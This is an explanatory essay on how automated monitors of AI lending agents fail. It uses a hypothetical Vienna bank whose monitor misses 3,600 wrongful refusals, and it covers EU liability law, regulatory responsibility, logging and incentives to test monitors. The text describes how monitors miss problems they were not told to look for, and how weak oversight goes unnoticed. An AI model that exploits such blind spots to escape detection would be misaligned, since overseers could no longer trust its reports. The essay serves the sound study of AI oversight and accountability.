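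A monitor with narrow instructions may be especially bad at reporting problems it was not told to look for. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) reports that AI models given a specific task leave out safety-critical signals that they would otherwise mention. A lending monitor told to check income figures might therefore fail to report signs in the same file that someone had forced the applicant to borrow. The paper also warns that people who trust a high-scoring system are unlikely to look for what it leaves out.

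Random samples are unlikely to catch a new kind of violation, but they are still useful because staff can find problems that no one told them to look for. Staff should read some unflagged files without a list of known violations and without seeing the monitor's answer. The bank also needs to study complaints and appeals, which may be the first sign of a new problem. Even with these checks, the bank cannot calculate a miss rate for kinds of violations it has never seen.

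Testers cannot count the violations a monitor misses until people agree on what a violation is. Langer and colleagues give the example of fairness, which has several definitions that no system can satisfy all at once. A monitor could correctly approve a set of loan refusals under one definition and correctly reject the same set under another.

Experts asked to resolve a disagreement over the right decision may disagree themselves. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, 51% of the professionals said they preferred male applicants and 60% said they preferred Germans, and each nationality tended to favour its own. A bank that used such a group's judgments as the correct answers would be measuring whether its monitor reproduced the group's preferences.

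The bank could instead have three officers separately judge 300 difficult refusals. If all three agree on 220 of them, it can use those to estimate the monitor's error rate, provided it has checked that the officers don't share an obvious bias. For the other 80, the bank needs to decide what its lending policy should be. Until it does, it should not count the monitor's answers on those cases as right or wrong, and it has no evidence to justify taking those cases away from human reviewers.

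## Who is responsible when an automated monitor fails

Even a well-tested monitor misses some errors, and someone then has to bear the loss. Suppose a bank in Vienna launches an AI agent for personal loans in January 2028, a month after the EU AI Act's oversight duties take effect. The agent reads each applicant's documents, summarises their income and decides whether to lend. In March an update makes it ignore the second payslip of anyone with two jobs. Of the 1,000 applicants it refuses each day, 40 should have received a loan. The error lasts 90 days and affects 3,600 people.

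The bank has bought a monitor from a software company. The monitor compares each refusal with the agent's income summary, which contains the same mistake, so it raises no alerts. One employee oversees the agent, and her dashboard stays green for all three months. She cannot open applicants' files, and only the IT department can stop the agent. The bank discovers the fault in June, when a care worker with two part-time jobs objects to her refusal and a loan officer reads both payslips.

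### What the applicant can claim

The care worker wanted to borrow €10,000 over five years at 6%. After the refusal she borrowed it elsewhere at 9%, which will cost her about €855 more in interest. She may get the refusal reversed by using her right to human intervention, but that will not repay the extra interest.

People harmed by a monitor's failure may have a claim against its vendor. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive, makes manufacturers liable for harm from defective products even if they took care. It counts software as a product, including software used over the internet, and treats providers of AI systems as manufacturers. If a product's sole purpose is to prevent damage, as with a smoke alarm, courts must consider any failure to do so when deciding whether it is defective.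 A monitor that raises no alert during 3,600 wrongful refusals is much like a smoke alarm that doesn't go off in a fire.

The claim fails because her loss was purely financial, and the directive covers only certain other kinds of harm to natural persons.

| Harm | Does the directive cover it? |
| --- | --- |
| The care worker pays €855 more in interest | No, this is purely financial loss |
| The fault mostly affects women, who more often have two part-time jobs | No, discrimination alone does not trigger liability |
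| An applicant develops a medically recognised depression | Possibly, if a defect caused it |
| Faulty software destroys a customer's family photos | Yes, if she cannot recover them for free |
| The bank loses profitable customers | No, only natural persons can claim |

For harm it covers, the directive makes a defect easier to prove. A court must presume a defect if the manufacturer fails to disclose relevant evidence when required, or if the product lacks logging that safety law requires. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant need only show that a defect is likely. The manufacturer may rebut these presumptions, but it cannot exclude its liability to the injured person by contract.

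The new rules apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Member states have to write them into national law. Januschewsky (2026) reported in *Neue Produkthaftung*, five days before the deadline, that the Austrian government had not yet put a bill before parliament.

The care worker's best claim is probably against the bank, under the GDPR. Article 82 gives people a right to compensation for financial and other damage caused by a breach. She could argue that the bank had no valid ground for letting software decide alone, or that it used inaccurate data about her income. She would have to prove the breach, her loss and the link between them, which could easily cost more than €855. A consumer organisation might bring many such claims together, but the other 3,599 applicants may not know that they have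 a claim.

### The liability law that the EU withdrew

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive for claims based on fault. The European Parliament's *AI liability directive* explains that the proposal would have created a rebuttable presumption that the defendant's fault caused the AI system's harmful output, and let courts order the disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems. It would have made it simpler to sue for people whom AI discriminates against in recruitment, for example, according to Silicon Republic's *EU withdraws its AI Liability Directive* (2025). People refused loans face similar problems of proof. Whether the care worker could recover a purely financial loss would still have depended on national law.

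The European Commission announced in February 2025 that it would drop the proposed AI Liability Directive because it saw "no foreseeable agreement", according to the IAPP's *European Commission withdraws AI Liability Directive from consideration*. It formally withdrew the proposal that October. Parliament's internal market committee had considered the proposal premature and unnecessary.

The argument has since revived. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for a new law in October to make AI companies liable for harm as other manufacturers are. Arba Kokalari, a centre-right member who led Parliament's work on the AI omnibus, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's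 head of technology policy, has repeatedly described the Act as sufficient for the risks of autonomous agents.

The AI Act is a good way to prevent failures like the one in Vienna. If the bank had given its overseer the authority and support that the Act requires, she might have found the fault in March. But the Act gives the care worker no right to compensation, so it does not replace a liability law.

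### Why the regulator holds the bank responsible

The bank's regulator will not accept the failure of a vendor's product as an excuse. Under the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, a bank that buys in technology services remains fully responsible for its legal duties. The FSB took the same view of AI monitoring in its draft.

This rule makes practical sense because the bank chose the monitor, decided how much to rely on it, and saved money by employing one overseer instead of several. The regulator can also inspect the bank, fine it or restrict its business, but usually has no such power over a small software vendor. If a contract could transfer the responsibility, the bank would have a reason to buy from whichever vendor accepted the most blame for the lowest price, even if that vendor could never pay for a failure.

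British regulators applied this reasoning after TSB's failed move to its supplier's platform. In 2022 the FCA and the PRA fined the bank itself £48.65 million, partly for managing its outsourcing badly. TSB also paid customers £32.7 million in redress.

In Vienna, the regulator would probably find the bank's human oversight easier to criticise than the missed refusals. The bank had assigned a person, as the AI Act requires of deployers, but she could neither see the decisions nor stop the agent. The regulator could establish this from her access rights in an afternoon, without knowing how the monitor works.

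### What the bank can recover from the vendor

The bank has lost money too. If each loan would have earned it €300 after funding costs and defaults, 3,600 wrongful refusals cost it €1.08 million. Because the Product Liability Directive does not compensate companies for lost business, the bank has to rely on its contract.

Suppose the bank pays the vendor €120,000 a year, and the contract caps damages at one year's fees. The bank could recover at most a ninth of its loss. It might recover nothing, because the vendor promised software that compares refusals with the agent's summary, and the software did so. Banks use similar terms when they are the seller. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) reports that JPMorgan makes the client bear losses from its AI agent.

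The industry argues for "shared responsibility". The Global Financial Markets Association (GFMA) wanted the Financial Stability Board (FSB) to recognise that cloud providers, model developers, software companies and banks each see and control different parts of an AI system. Most large language models that banks use come from a few companies, which do not share their training data, testing methods or validation data. Banks may also lack the bargaining power to demand better terms and may struggle to switch suppliers. They may therefore be unable to comply when regulators tell them to manage the risk by contract or plan how to leave a supplier.

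GFMA wants vendors to provide standard documents on their systems' data, quality and limitations, and to disclose material changes promptly. It also wants regulators to treat reliance on a few AI providers as a risk to the whole financial system. It supports "clear accountability at the firm level" and does not ask regulators to release banks from responsibility.

These complaints are fair, but they would not excuse the bank in Vienna. Even without the vendor's training data, its staff could have run a seeded test with 50 wrongly refused applicants, including some with two jobs, and found that the monitor ignored payslips. If a vendor's contract forbids such tests, the bank should not let the product replace human review.

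The information gap matters more after the test, because only the vendor knows when an update has made the result out of date, so it makes sense to legally require vendors to tell customers about changes. Under DORA, contracts for technology that supports critical or important functions must already give the bank and its regulator rights of access and audit. The EU and the UK can also directly oversee technology suppliers that they designate as critical to finance, but a company that sells one monitoring tool is unlikely to qualify.

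Shared responsibility could also leave the care worker worse off if the bank and the vendor each blamed the other. The Product Liability Directive avoids this problem for the harm it covers by letting the injured person claim the full amount from any of the companies liable for the same damage. The companies then settle the shares among themselves. A similar rule for financial harm would make the vendor liable too, without reducing what the bank owes its applicants.

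### When the logs do not show what happened

The bank has to find the 3,600 applicants before anyone can compensate them. The agent's log records each decision and income figure, but not how many payslips the applicant sent. The monitor's log is in the vendor's own format and shows only "no concern". GFMA complains that logs and controls from different AI providers are often incompatible, so a bank that uses several must build separate monitoring for each.

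Without a better log, staff would have to reread all 90,000 refusals from the three months. At three minutes each, this would take 4,500 hours, or about 640 working days for one person. If the log had recorded the number of payslips, a simple search would have produced a short list.

Even a complete log may not show why the bank trusted the result. Devin argues in *Response to the Financial Stability Board consultation* that performance monitoring and human oversight do not always show why relying on a particular AI output was justified at the time. In Vienna, the bank can prove that the monitor ran on every refusal, but not that anyone had a good reason to believe a "no concern" result for someone with two jobs. A record of what the bank had tested, and on which types of applicant, would help show whether anyone did.

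### The employee with the green dashboard

The bank's internal report might conclude that its overseer failed to notice the problem, which is formally true because noticing problems was her job. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes this kind of blame. A moral crumple zone is a person who is blamed for an automated system's failure despite having had little control over it. EPIC, an organisation that promotes ethnography, explains that a moral crumple zone protects the technological system at the expense of the nearest human operator, whereas a car's crumple zone protects the driver.

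Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) uses airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, yet US regulations make the pilots responsible throughout, and courts have consistently upheld this. The overseer in Vienna was in a weaker position than a pilot, who has instruments, training and a way to take the controls, because she had only one coloured light and the IT department's phone number.

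Her legal risk is probably small. The AI Act makes the bank responsible for organising oversight, and Austrian law limits what an employer can recover from an employee who made an honest mistake. But she could lose her job or her reputation, and the bank could cite her dismissal as evidence that it had dealt with the problem, even though the monitor would still ignore payslips.

People who oversee AI sometimes deserve blame when it fails. If customers' complaints had reached the overseer in April and she had filed them unread, she would be partly responsible. To judge her fairly, an investigator would have to establish what she could see, what she could stop, and whether she had warned anyone that her access or authority was too limited. The manager who designed her role had more control than she did, because he could have given her access to files or paid for a test. Regimes that hold senior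 managers responsible, such as the UK's, therefore carry less risk that an overseer will be blamed for a failure she had little power to prevent, provided that the manager cannot pass the blame down.

GFMA argues that regulators should judge human oversight by whether it works in practice, not by whether a review step formally exists. By that standard, the bank had no human oversight of its agent, so the overseer cannot be blamed for failing to provide it.

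### Whether liability gives the bank enough reason to test

In principle, a bank that has to pay for a monitor's mistakes will test the monitor whenever the test costs less than the harm it is likely to prevent. This works best when customers notice the harm. TSB's customers knew at once that they could not use their accounts, but a wrongful loan refusal looks like any other, so the borrower may assume that she earned too little.

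Suppose a yearly test costs the Vienna bank €100,000 and would prevent the failure, which otherwise has a 5% chance of happening each year. Suppose also that every wrongly refused applicant loses €855, as the care worker did, and that 1% of them successfully claim it back.

| | Cost if the failure happens | Average cost a year, at a 5% chance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bank's lost profit | €1,080,000 | €54,000 |
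| Compensation to the 1% who claim | €31,000 | €1,500 |
| **Total that the bank bears** | **€1,111,000** | **€55,500** |
| Total harm to the bank and all applicants | €4,158,000 | €208,000 |

The combined benefit of the test to the bank and its applicants is more than twice its price, but the bank would save money by skipping it. Almost all of the bank's incentive to run the test comes from avoiding lost profit, and very little comes from avoiding compensation. Lost profit would give the bank no reason to prevent a fault that refused only applicants from whom it expected to earn nothing.

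A regulator could change this by making the bank find and repay every affected applicant, including those who never complained. On these figures, if about 30% of such failures came to light, the bank would then have enough reason to test. Fines would further lower the share needed. But the bank can make discovery less likely by keeping poor logs or not looking for wrongful refusals.

Holding the firm liable is therefore necessary but probably too weak by itself when customers cannot detect the harm. It works much better if the regulator also requires the test, because a bank that skips the test then breaks a rule, even if no applicant ever finds out why she was refused.
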